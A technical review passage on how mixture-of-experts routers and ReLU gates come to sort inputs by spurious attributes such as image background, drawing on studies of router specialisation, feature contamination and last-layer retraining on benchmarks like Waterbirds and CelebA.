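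The router again depends on the experts, because its weights align with the cluster means only after each expert has partly learned the feature specific to one cluster. Before then, the experts are too similar to give the router a useful gradient. Kawata and colleagues' simulation trained eight experts for 3.5 million steps before training the router for 300 steps. The property that the router finds can be faint. In the proof, the noise in each high-dimensional input is far larger than the cluster mean.

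The proof relies on separate training phases: first the experts, then the router, then the experts again from new random weights. Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, analyse the more usual joint training under soft routing, with a gate that weights each expert independently instead of through a softmax. A fixed "teacher" mixture generates the targets, and a "student" mixture with more experts learns to imitate it. Let e be the match between a student expert and a teacher expert, and r the match between their gate weights. Early in training,

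- e grows in proportion to e²
- r grows in proportion to e³.

The gate's progress thus depends on the expert's progress, not its own. The gate barely moves while e is small, and both quickly approach a perfect match once e is large. In a simulation with five teacher experts, 25 student experts and 1,000 input dimensions, exactly one student expert and its gate weights converged to each teacher expert. This result shows that the student's gate can recover the division the teacher used to generate the targets. It does not show that a router discovers groups in its inputs, because the inputs in this model are random noise without clusters.

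In all three proofs, the experts begin to differ, and the router then learns which inputs suit which expert. If experts in a shortcut problem first differed in how well they handled each value of the spurious attribute, the same mechanism should lead the router to sort by that attribute. This is an inference, because none of the proofs covers such a case. Kawata et al. and Chen et al. both use data in which the average target is the same in every cluster.

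### What do routers in trained vision models respond to?

Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) report an early large-scale analysis in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*. They placed sparse layers with 32 experts each inside vision transformers, where the router sends individual image patches to experts. They trained a model on about 300 million images, adapted it to ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and recorded which experts the patches of each class went to. In the last few layers, particular experts received most of the weight for small sets of classes. In the early layers, routing correlated with a patch's position in the image and had little to do with class. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that early experts may handle properties common to all classes, such as backgrounds, basic shapes and colours, but they did not test this separately.

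Routes can correlate with classes even when the router does not respond to the causal feature. If most pictures of a class share a background, a router that responds to that background will produce the same correlation.

*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) found a related discrepancy by examining the experts directly. The researchers trained convolutional networks in which the first three blocks were shared and a gate then chose two of 4, 8 or 16 experts for the whole image. The networks learned to match two altered versions of the same photograph, using 100,000 unlabelled photographs. For each number of experts, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starts.

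The routes suggested that the experts specialised by type of object. Most received mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects, and this split recurred across the independently trained networks. Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the gate, sent every image through every expert and measured each expert's response. With images like those in training, one expert appeared to respond most strongly to deer. On a broader collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed images, whatever object they showed.

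They also compared routes and responses with 66 properties that a separate project had derived from human judgements of similarity. For one expert in a four-expert network, the strongest predictors were:

| | Strongest predictor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate score | animal-related | powdery or earth-related | food-related |
| Strength of the expert's response | fine-grained pattern | repetitive or spiky | animal-related |

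The 66 properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in gate scores across the four experts, but only 13% to 20% of the variation in the experts' responses, so they don't capture most of what drives those responses.

An analysis of routes alone would have missed the response to texture. But the networks had no labels to predict, so texture was not a shortcut to a label, and a labelled task might produce a different division between the experts. Despite their different preferences, the experts separated pairs of object categories about equally well, including categories that the gate rarely sent to them. The three shared blocks may partly explain this, since they train on every image.

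### What do routers in language models respond to?

The next two studies are about language models, so their findings may not apply to routers that sort whole photographs, even though both kinds of router have the same linear form.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) start from a router that multiplies a token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, by a matrix P to obtain one score per expert. For two tokens, the difference in scores is P(h₁ − h₂), so tokens with sufficiently similar hidden states must receive similar scores. Dissimilar hidden states can receive either similar or different scores, because P can ignore some of the differences between them. Measurements on five pretrained models showed both patterns.

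A linear router can respond to an attribute only if the layers before it represent that attribute and its weights pick up that part of the representation. If those layers encode the background of a photograph more strongly than the bird, sorting by background is easier. This point about photographs is an inference from the form of the router.

The study also found that changing which language model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as changing the question, although the writer is irrelevant to the mathematics. Wang and colleagues passed 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. Two solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, and two solutions to different questions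 by the same model overlapped about as much.

*RouterInterp* examines what the inputs to one expert have in common. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert in two language models, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and they grouped all such features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features would fall into one cluster if they shared a single theme and about 16.6 clusters if they were random. The averages for the two models were 11.3 and 10.8. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

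The researchers also had a language model describe each expert, and tested whether another model could use the description to predict when the router would choose that expert. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60 for the two mixture-of-experts models, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. Always predicting that the router would choose the expert would have scored 0.26.

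An expert that receives most photographs with water may receive many other kinds of image too, so calling it a "water expert" could be misleading. *RouterInterp* also leaves open whether routers group inputs because they contain similar features or because they need similar processing. This question is central to shortcut learning because a waterbird on land resembles other land photographs but needs the same label as other waterbirds.

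### Does load balancing change what the router responds to?

A load-balancing penalty can affect which properties a router uses, even though it contains no information about them. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state in a batch as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all inputs and ξ differs between them. If μ raises one expert's score more than the others', it does so for every input, and that expert becomes overloaded. They prove, for a simplified penalty and assuming small scores, that loads can be nearly even only if μ affects all the scores equally, in which case μ has no influence on the route.

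Their measurements are consistent with this result but do not isolate the cause. In gpt-oss-20b, a language model trained with a balancing penalty, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, while the router gave less weight to what they had in common. Trinity-Mini's router, which balances its load without a penalty, did not reduce this weight. However, the two models were also trained with different algorithms, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth.

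The effect depends on the mix of inputs over which the penalty is computed. Suppose a gate sorts photographs between two experts by background. If a batch has equal numbers of land and water photographs, the penalty stays at its minimum. The background is then part of ξ, and the penalty does not discourage sorting by it. If the whole batch comes from a single camera that always faces a lake, the penalty rises because one expert receives everything. In that case the background is part of μ, and the penalty does discourage sorting by it.

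Balancing the load within small batches can also disrupt useful specialisation. Qiu and others (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that it made language models use the same experts for texts on different topics. *RouterInterp* proposes that this happens because a small batch contains few topics, so the penalty forces the router to spread each topic over many experts. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the common part of the hidden states varies from one small batch to the next, so the router cannot settle on informative directions. Neither study trained models with different batch sizes to decide between the two explanations.

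### How can one test whether a gate relies on an attribute?

The simplest test is to count how often each expert receives each group. Counting by class alone is not enough, as the Waterbirds training images show. Suppose one gate sends every photograph with water to expert A, and another gate sends every waterbird to expert A. Expert A then receives these shares:

| Images | Gate sorts by background | Gate sorts by bird |
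|---|---|---|
| All waterbirds | 95% | 100% |
| All landbirds | 5% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 100% | 0% |

The gates look almost the same in the first two rows but differ completely in the two minority groups. Counts by group still show only a correlation, because the gate might respond to a third property that correlates with the background, such as the overall colour of the image.

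Changing only the attribute gives stronger evidence. Because Waterbirds images are composites, a researcher can paste the same bird onto a different background and record whether its route changes or, under soft routing, how far the gate weights move. Pasting the bird onto another background of the same type provides a control, since any edit may disturb the gate. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling or reversing text made routing in language models less certain. In a model that routes each patch separately, the new background patches will take different routes, so the useful measurement is whether the routes of the bird patches also change.

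They ran a comparable test on gpt-oss-20b, placing the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. The first layer's router sent the word to largely the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This suggests testing each layer separately in image models, because a router deep in the network can respond to the background even on patches that do not show it.

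A change of route matters only if the experts would give different answers. Forcing an input through an expert that the gate did not choose, as Tangtartharakul and Storrs did to measure responses, can establish this. The earlier worked example, with ρ = 0.95, shows the patterns to expect. Each cell gives accuracy on the majority groups, then on the minority groups:

| Experts | Expert chosen by the gate | The other expert | Random expert |
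|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Optimal on their own inputs | 99.3% / 31.8% | 31.8% / 99.3% | 65.6% / 65.6% |
| Corrected for class ratio | 84.1% / 84.1% | 84.1% / 84.1% | 84.1% / 84.1% |

If the expert that the gate rejected classifies minority inputs more accurately, the division by attribute is harming them. But if every expert is equally accurate, the gate may rely entirely on the attribute without affecting accuracy.

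The last column corresponds to a test in which Riquelme and colleagues replaced the learned routers in a trained vision model with random ones, one at a time. This had little effect on accuracy in most layers, but accuracy fell sharply when they replaced either of the last two routers. When they replaced all the routers from the first layer up to a given depth, performance fell quickly as the number of random routers grew. Testing one layer at a time can therefore understate how much a model depends on its routes.

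Random routing measures how much the routes matter, but not which property determines them. To test for that property, one could shuffle routes only among images with the same background. If the gate responds to the background alone, these images all have the same route and the shuffle changes nothing. If the gate also responds to the bird, the shuffle will send some birds to experts the gate did not choose for them, and accuracy will fall if those experts classify them less accurately.

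## Do networks without a router gate on spurious attributes too?

An ordinary network has no router, but its units switch on and off from one input to the next, and the set that is on determines how the network treats that input. The usual unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With one hidden layer of such units, the network's output is

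f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · 1[wⱼ·x > 0] · (wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the weights from the input to unit j, vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, and 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. For all inputs that switch on the same units, f is a single linear function. The indicator acts as a gate with weight 0 or 1, and vⱼ(wⱼ·x) acts as a linear expert.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treated ReLUs as gates and observed in experiments that the gates hold almost all the information a ReLU network learns. Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove that a ReLU network of any depth is exactly a mixture of linear experts. Each path through the hidden units is one expert, and its gate is open only if every unit on the path is on.

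### A network that switches by background

Four hidden units are enough to rebuild the earlier worked example without a router. The input consists of the background a (+1 for water, −1 for land) and the bird feature z_c. The units compute

- h₁ = ReLU(5a + z_c) and h₂ = ReLU(5a − z_c)
- h₃ = ReLU(−5a + z_c) and h₄ = ReLU(−5a − z_c).

As long as z_c lies between −5 and 5, which it almost always does, the background alone decides which units are on. Water switches on h₁ and h₂, which then equal 5 + z_c and 5 − z_c. Land switches on h₃ and h₄, with the same two values. What the network does with the bird depends on the output weights:

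| Output weights v₁ to v₄ | Output on water | Output on land | Minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | +1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1.294, −0.706, 0.706, −1.294 | 2z_c + 2.94 | 2z_c − 2.94 | 31.8% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2z_c | 2z_c | 84.1% |

These are the same constant, optimal and corrected experts, implemented in one small network. As with the mixture's gate, we can't tell from perfect sorting by background whether the network underuses the bird. A network can also use the shortcut without switching units, because the second row is the same linear rule as before and needs no hidden units. Switching becomes necessary when the meaning of z_c flips with the background, because no linear rule can handle that case. Output weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1 handle it.

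### Where the analogy breaks down

In a ReLU network, the same weights wⱼ determine whether a unit is on and what it outputs. For the background to control whether h₁ is on, its weight has to outweigh the bird's, so h₁ outputs a large background term along with the bird, and h₂ has to cancel that term. A mixture's gate has its own weights, so it could respond to the background while its experts did not.

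Lorik and colleagues tested how much this sharing matters by building a variant with separate weights for the gates. In a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the variant reached 73.2% test accuracy, the ReLU network 72.2%, and a network with no gates 40.8%. With a ResNet, the variant did slightly worse than the ReLU version. Ordinary accuracy therefore depends heavily on having gates and only a little on whether they share weights with the experts.

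The number of experts is a bigger obstacle. Four hidden layers of 16 units contain 16⁴, or 65,536, paths. Many are open at once, and each unit belongs to thousands of them, so there is no short list of gate scores to compare with the background, as there is in a mixture with four experts. Lorik and colleagues also show that the inputs that open a path can form several disconnected regions, and that a tiny change in the weights can change those regions drastically.

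Researchers can still interfere with the gates. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each unit's output into its magnitude and its sign, which for a ReLU records whether the unit is on. Flipping 20% of the signs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about chance in a fully connected network and a ResNet-18. When they replaced every magnitude with a random number but kept the original signs, the ResNet-18 still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the fully connected network with ReLUs lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of signs, because flipped signs disturb all later layers, whereas the researchers restored the correct signs at each layer when they randomized the magnitudes.

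The result extends the gate view to smooth units such as GELU and SiLU, which weaken negative inputs instead of blocking them. It shows that activation patterns carry most of the information about the class in these networks. Göring and colleagues did not use data with a spurious attribute, so their result does not show which property of the image sets the pattern.

### Do units specialise by group?

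The most direct evidence that ordinary networks learn to sort inputs by group comes from synthetic data. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on a regression task with 25 clusters. Each cluster had its own mean and its own predictive direction, and the networks received no cluster labels. Of the roughly 3,880 ReLU units that mattered to the output, about 16% had weights that lined up with the mean and predictive direction of a single cluster. Essentially none did when the researchers randomised the directions of the weights. About two thirds of the specialised units drew more than half of their activation energy (average squared output) from their own cluster.

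They also tested units that multiply a ReLU gate by a separately weighted linear term, making them more like a real mixture of experts. Of the specialised units of this type, 96% responded mainly to their own cluster. Separate gate weights may make it easier for units to separate the clusters cleanly, though the figure was only 72% for units with a smoother gate.

Kawata and colleagues proved that a network not divided into experts can fail on clustered data, but noise hid the clusters in their setup. Abedsoltan and colleagues used well-separated clusters. Neither study made the cluster a spurious attribute.

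Researchers who trained ordinary networks on data with a spurious attribute have found units devoted to it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined a skin lesion classifier in which the spurious attribute was a coloured patch beside the lesion, and reports units that responded to the patch or other irrelevant areas, units that responded to the lesion, and units that responded to both. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), a four-layer network trained on an artificial logical task separated into two sub-networks, and the core units in each layer drew mainly on core units in the layer below. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) mathematically analyses the competition between spurious and core features. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, finds that shortcuts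 are spread across layers.

A unit that responds to a patch may simply add evidence for one label, as the attribute term does in a linear classifier, without acting as a gate. To show gating, one would have to change the attribute and find that the network then processes the causal feature differently.

### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) proposes a theory in which whether a network comes to gate on an attribute depends on which pathways learn fastest. It studies *gated deep linear networks*, in which units are linear but a gate can turn each unit or connection off for a given input. The researchers specify the gates in advance, as part of the data, so the network does not learn them.

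With the gates fixed, each pathway learns like a linear network trained only on the inputs for which it is open. Its speed depends on how many pathways share its weights and on how strongly input and target correlate, averaged over all inputs with those for which the pathway is closed counted as zero. Saxe and colleagues derive the exact course of learning for gradient descent on squared error, provided that the pathways' correlation matrices share principal directions and the weights start aligned with them. Simulations that started from small random weights closely matched the predictions.

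The main example from Saxe and colleagues has ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, which makes 100 tasks. One network could give each task its own pathway, and another could send all 100 through a common middle layer. At the same weights and error, the middle layer learns 100 times faster in the shared design, and the outer layers learn ten times faster. If both designs coexist in one network, the shared pathway reduces the error before the dedicated ones have learned much, which they call a *neural race*. In tests on altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, once training covered about 40% of the combinations of input and output, networks could handle combinations they had never seen, but only when the initial weights were small.

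Applied to the bird example, the theory gives a prediction that Saxe and colleagues did not test. The correlations that drive early learning, calculated with ρ = 0.95, are:

| What the pathway responds to | Always open | Open only on water |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Bird feature | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bird feature whose meaning flips with the background | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, a pathway that is always open has twice the correlation of one that opens only on water, because it learns from all the data. An ordinary network should therefore learn both the shortcut and the bird through shared units, without gating on the background. The gated pathway has the higher correlation only in the last row, where the contributions from the two backgrounds cancel in a shared pathway. On this account, networks gate on an attribute when the meaning of another feature depends on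 it, not merely when the attribute correlates with the label.

This prediction assumes fixed gates, which real ReLU networks do not have. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Make Haste Slowly*. For any ReLU network, one can construct a gated linear network with the same output throughout training by copying when each unit is on. The construction is informative only if a few gating patterns suffice, so they looked for tasks where this holds.

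In one task, the label followed an exclusive-or rule on two inputs (it depended on whether they agreed, which no linear function can express), but a third input also separated the classes, with a margin of 2Δ. One gated network was built to use the third input and another to use the exclusive-or rule, and simulated ReLU networks behaved like whichever of the two learned faster. The calculated switch comes at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network learns a nonlinear solution even though a linear one would still classify every example correctly, so ReLU networks do not always learn the simplest rule that fits.

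The other task is closer to gating on an attribute. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to output some properties that held in every context and others that held in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two of the three contexts, with no unit specific to a single context. With four and five contexts, each contextual pathway was open in all but one of them.

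For a single hidden layer on this task, they prove that units can gate only by context or by isolating a single example, because the gating weights also carry the signal. They then argue that only one gating scheme matches the ReLU network's loss over time, and that it learns fastest. The last step of the argument uses simulation to compare the two remaining candidates. The results depend on the same alignment assumptions as the earlier theory. With two hidden layers, alignment happened at different times in different runs, and the match was only approximate.

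A search for "water units" could thus miss gating that the network spreads over units open in several contexts. Waterbirds has only two backgrounds, so a unit open in all but one of them would still look background-specific. The contrast with the cluster-specific units of Abedsoltan and colleagues may come from the tasks, since sharing units helps when contexts have many properties in common but not when clusters have unrelated predictive directions.

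### Features absorbed without a correlation

In the examples so far, the background helped the network either predict the label or interpret the bird. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a ReLU network can also learn background features that help with neither.

In their model, core features have the same sign as the label, so they predict it perfectly. Background features are independent of the label, point in directions perpendicular to the core features, and range in strength from 0 to 1 in training and from −1 to 0 at test time. The network has one hidden layer, with fixed output weights and a penalty on large hidden weights.

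Early in training, random differences make some units respond more to one class than to the other, and training strengthens the preference. For a unit that favours waterbirds, the push towards a background feature of strength b is proportional to the average of

(1[waterbird] − 1[landbird]) · 1[unit is on] · b.

If the unit is on equally often for both classes, the two terms cancel. Suppose it is on for 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, and that b averages 0.5 for both classes. The average is then 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2, so the unit's weight on the background grows. The same happens in units that favour landbirds. Zhang and colleagues call this *feature contamination*. They prove that a linear network stays almost free of it, because without an on-off term the two terms cancel.

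A network with two ReLU units illustrates the damage. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let b represent the background, and let the network output ReLU(y + b) − ReLU(−y + b). In training, b = 0.5 gives scores of 1.5 for waterbirds and −1.5 for landbirds. At b = −0.5 the scores shrink to 0.5 and −0.5. At b = −1 both are zero, although the bird has not changed, because the background has closed the gates that pass the bird's signal. The theorem shows that the loss approaches zero in distribution but stays substantial out of distribution. It does not imply that accuracy falls to chance.

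The same arithmetic applies to an expert behind an attribute gate. If the expert receives 19 waterbirds for every landbird, it is like a unit that is on for 95% of one class and 5% of the other, so it should learn whatever else its inputs have in common. This is an inference, as no experiment has tested it on a mixture of experts.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an effect beyond correlation in deep networks using CLIP, an image model that remains relatively accurate when the test distribution changes. They trained new networks of the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's internal representations and fitted linear classifiers on top. The copies nearly matched CLIP in distribution, but on out-of-distribution test sets based on ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap between standard models and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in CLIP's representations cannot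 explain the rest of the gap, because such correlations should affect both networks equally.

That argument does not rule out the correlation account. A copy learns to match CLIP only on the training images. If the backgrounds in those images correlate with CLIP's features for objects, the copy can learn to produce those features from the backgrounds, which is a shortcut that CLIP does not use.

Zhang and colleagues' other evidence bears more directly on the mechanism. After training, most units in the copies were rarely active for most classes and often active for a few, as the theory requires. They also added red borders to CIFAR-10 images, independently of class. Visualised features of a ResNet trained on these images differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the originals. The visualisations suggest that the network learned the irrelevant colour, but they do not measure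 how much this reduced its accuracy.

Feature contamination can make a network depend on the background even when ρ is 0.5, which accounts based on correlation alone would not predict. Balancing the groups may therefore not remove every dependence on the background. This failure differs from the one in Waterbirds, where the test set recombines birds and backgrounds that both occur in training, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model the background takes values that training never contained. It is also not a shortcut in the strict sense, since it can do harm without any change in a correlation with the label.

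Preventing units from favouring one class would remove the cause of contamination, but it may reduce test accuracy. When Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed apart the activation patterns of images in the same class, test accuracy fell sharply while training accuracy stayed high. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest restricting training updates to the directions of the core features, but nobody knows how to find those directions without being told which features are core. They also conjecture that pre-training on diverse data helps because it makes the network represent irrelevant features linearly, without removing them.

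## Is the causal feature never learned, or learned and not used?

A classifier that "ignores" the causal feature may never compute it, or may compute it but give it little weight in the output. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish these cases. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, one network's last hidden layer holds only the background a, while another's holds both a and the bird feature z_c, but its output layer gives z_c a weight of zero. Both networks answer by background, so they score 95% in distribution and 0% on the minority groups. If we fit a new output layer on data in which a and y are uncorrelated, the second network reaches 84.1% in every group, while the first averages 50% across the groups.

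### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) turned this idea into a method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network by ERM on the skewed data, discard its last layer, freeze the remaining layers, and fit a logistic regression to the frozen features. They fit this regression on held-out data, balancing the groups by keeping all of the smallest group and sampling the others down to its size.

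They tried it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious attribute. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, the comparison method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, and needs a group label for every training example.

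| Data set | ERM | ERM, then new last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

In-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, the same kind of trade-off as in the worked example.

A second test needs no retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained at ρ = 0.95, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for one trained with no minority examples. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

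Blanking out the attribute can still leave a cue. In the *Dominoes* images, a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above a harder picture that determines the label. An empty upper half may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the last layer was also refitted as a second test. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the last layer recovered high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing. If the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, refitting recovered high accuracy only when the training correlation was 99% or lower. So a network can fail to learn the causal feature, but in these tests that happened only when the shortcut was perfect and the causal feature was much harder to learn.

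### Where the features come from

A good score after retraining shows that the features are present, but not that training on the skewed data put them there, because the Waterbirds networks began with ImageNet weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They fitted only a last layer, on balanced data, to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and never on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger model, pre-trained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species as classes, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main benchmark for feature learning. On CelebA and on sets of satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the task improved the features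 of every model they tried.

Their comparison of training methods is stronger evidence about the last layer. Before retraining, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst Waterbirds group and group DRO scored 90.6%. With new last layers, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across all their data sets, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two percentage points once both had a new last layer. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from weighting features better, not from learning features that ERM had missed.

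Without pre-training, the gains can be smaller. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights and measured accuracy on the minority groups. On Waterbirds, a new last layer raised this accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%. But group DRO, the best method they tested on that data set, reached only 76.7%, so much of the shortfall probably reflects how hard it is to learn to classify birds from 4,795 images. On a set of animal photographs, the new last layer raised accuracy from 39.8% to 63.2%.

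The balance of the retraining data also matters. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself helped. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the last-layer retraining. A new last layer brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Similarly, refitting the output layer in the worked example at the original ρ would return the same weights. They also found that a network with a new last layer did about as well as one trained throughout at the ratio used for that layer. This supports the view that skewed data had done little damage to the features, though all their networks were pre-trained.

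### Features that are present but hard to separate

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, prove in a simplified model that the success of retraining depends on how noisy the two features are. Their model is a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. The causal feature determines the label up to noise with variance η_c², and the label determines the spurious feature up to noise with variance η_s². The rule with the lowest training loss gives the causal feature a share of

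η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²).

If η_c² = 1 and η_s² = 4, the share is 80%, and if the variances are swapped, it is 20%. A new last layer then has to scale up the network's features to recover the full causal signal, which also scales up the spurious feature, and that feature is pure noise at test time. In the first case, the error after long training and a new last layer is at most 1.25 times the best possible. In the second, a gap provably remains however long training lasts.

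Waterbirds is a favourable case for learning the causal feature, because species determines the label exactly while the background is wrong 5% of the time. When Ye and colleagues added more noise to the causal feature than to the spurious one in Dominoes images, training made the pre-trained features worse for retraining than they were before. The worked example resembles the Dominoes case, because the bird feature alone predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time and the background does so 95% of the time.

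A single unit can also mix the causal and spurious features. In *Complexity Matters*, separate sub-networks learned the two features, and retraining worked mainly by reducing the last layer's weights on the spurious one. The skin lesion classifier in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* separated them less cleanly. In its training data, coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Although 96% of the new layer's weights were zero, some of the units it still used responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when there was one.

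Chew and Wang trace such mixing to a step in most convolutional networks that averages each feature map over the whole image. In Dominoes images, a single map often responded to the digit at some locations and to the causal picture at others. The average merges the two, and the last layer can remove the digit's part only if other units supply enough information to subtract it. To measure the effect, they replaced one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The causal half accounted for this share of the total change:

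| Network | Share due to the causal half |
|---|---|
| Trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM | 69.9% |
| ERM, then new last layer | 81.6% |
| ERM, then new last layer and new weighting of locations | 95.2% |

In the last row, a weighted average replaces the plain one, and a small attention module computes the weights from the image. The module and the last layer were trained on balanced data while the rest of the network stayed frozen. The frozen network therefore already contained the causal feature, but in a form that the last layer could not fully use. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the new weighting did no better than retraining the last layer alone.

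### Which layers are responsible?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the weights on the features, not in the features themselves. This seems to conflict with Tsoy and Konstantinov, who find that shortcuts involve the whole network. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a vision transformer (DeiT-Ti) on clean and skewed versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. In the clean version of each data set, the attribute was unrelated to the label. In the more skewed version, the attribute matched the label by design in 127 of every 128 images, which makes ρ about 0.996 in the two-class data sets.

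They split each network into six blocks, the sixth being the final linear layer, and trained hybrids. A hybrid shares its first few blocks with a network that is learning from one version of the data, while its remaining blocks learn from the other version. All the blocks train at the same time, so the later ones can adapt gradually to the earlier ones. Two quantities follow, both measured on clean test data as shares of the error that the skew adds:

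- *Encoding* is the part of the added error that disappears when the first blocks come from the clean network and the rest learn from skewed data.
- *Forgetting* is the part that remains when the first blocks come from the skewed network and the rest learn from clean data.

The table shows how much each additional block contributes in a pre-trained ResNet-18. The skew raised its error from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds and from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA.

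| Block | Encoding, Waterbirds | Encoding, CelebA | Forgetting, Waterbirds | Forgetting, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% | −0.2% |
| 2 | 11.7% | −3.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 64.5% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4% | 6.2% | 67.0% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise their results as showing that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deeper layers mostly forget causal ones. The forgetting in deeper layers holds throughout their results, but where the spurious feature is encoded depends on the attribute. The transformer encoded the corner digit mainly in its second and third blocks, while on CelebA every architecture did so mostly in the fifth block.

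Much of the apparent conflict with DFR comes from the word "forgetting". Training only the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds of the added error (67.0%, last row), so Kirichenko and colleagues would say that the network has learned the feature but not used it. Across the four architectures and three data sets, this training removed 67% to 88% of the added error in pre-trained networks. In networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights, it removed 66% with ResNet-18 and 62% with VGG-11.

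The encoding columns show that training the last layer on skewed data adds almost no error if the first five blocks of the Waterbirds network come from clean training. DFR cannot detect this. So although the last layer is a good place to repair the shortcut, it hardly acquires one unless the earlier layers have learned to encode the spurious attribute.

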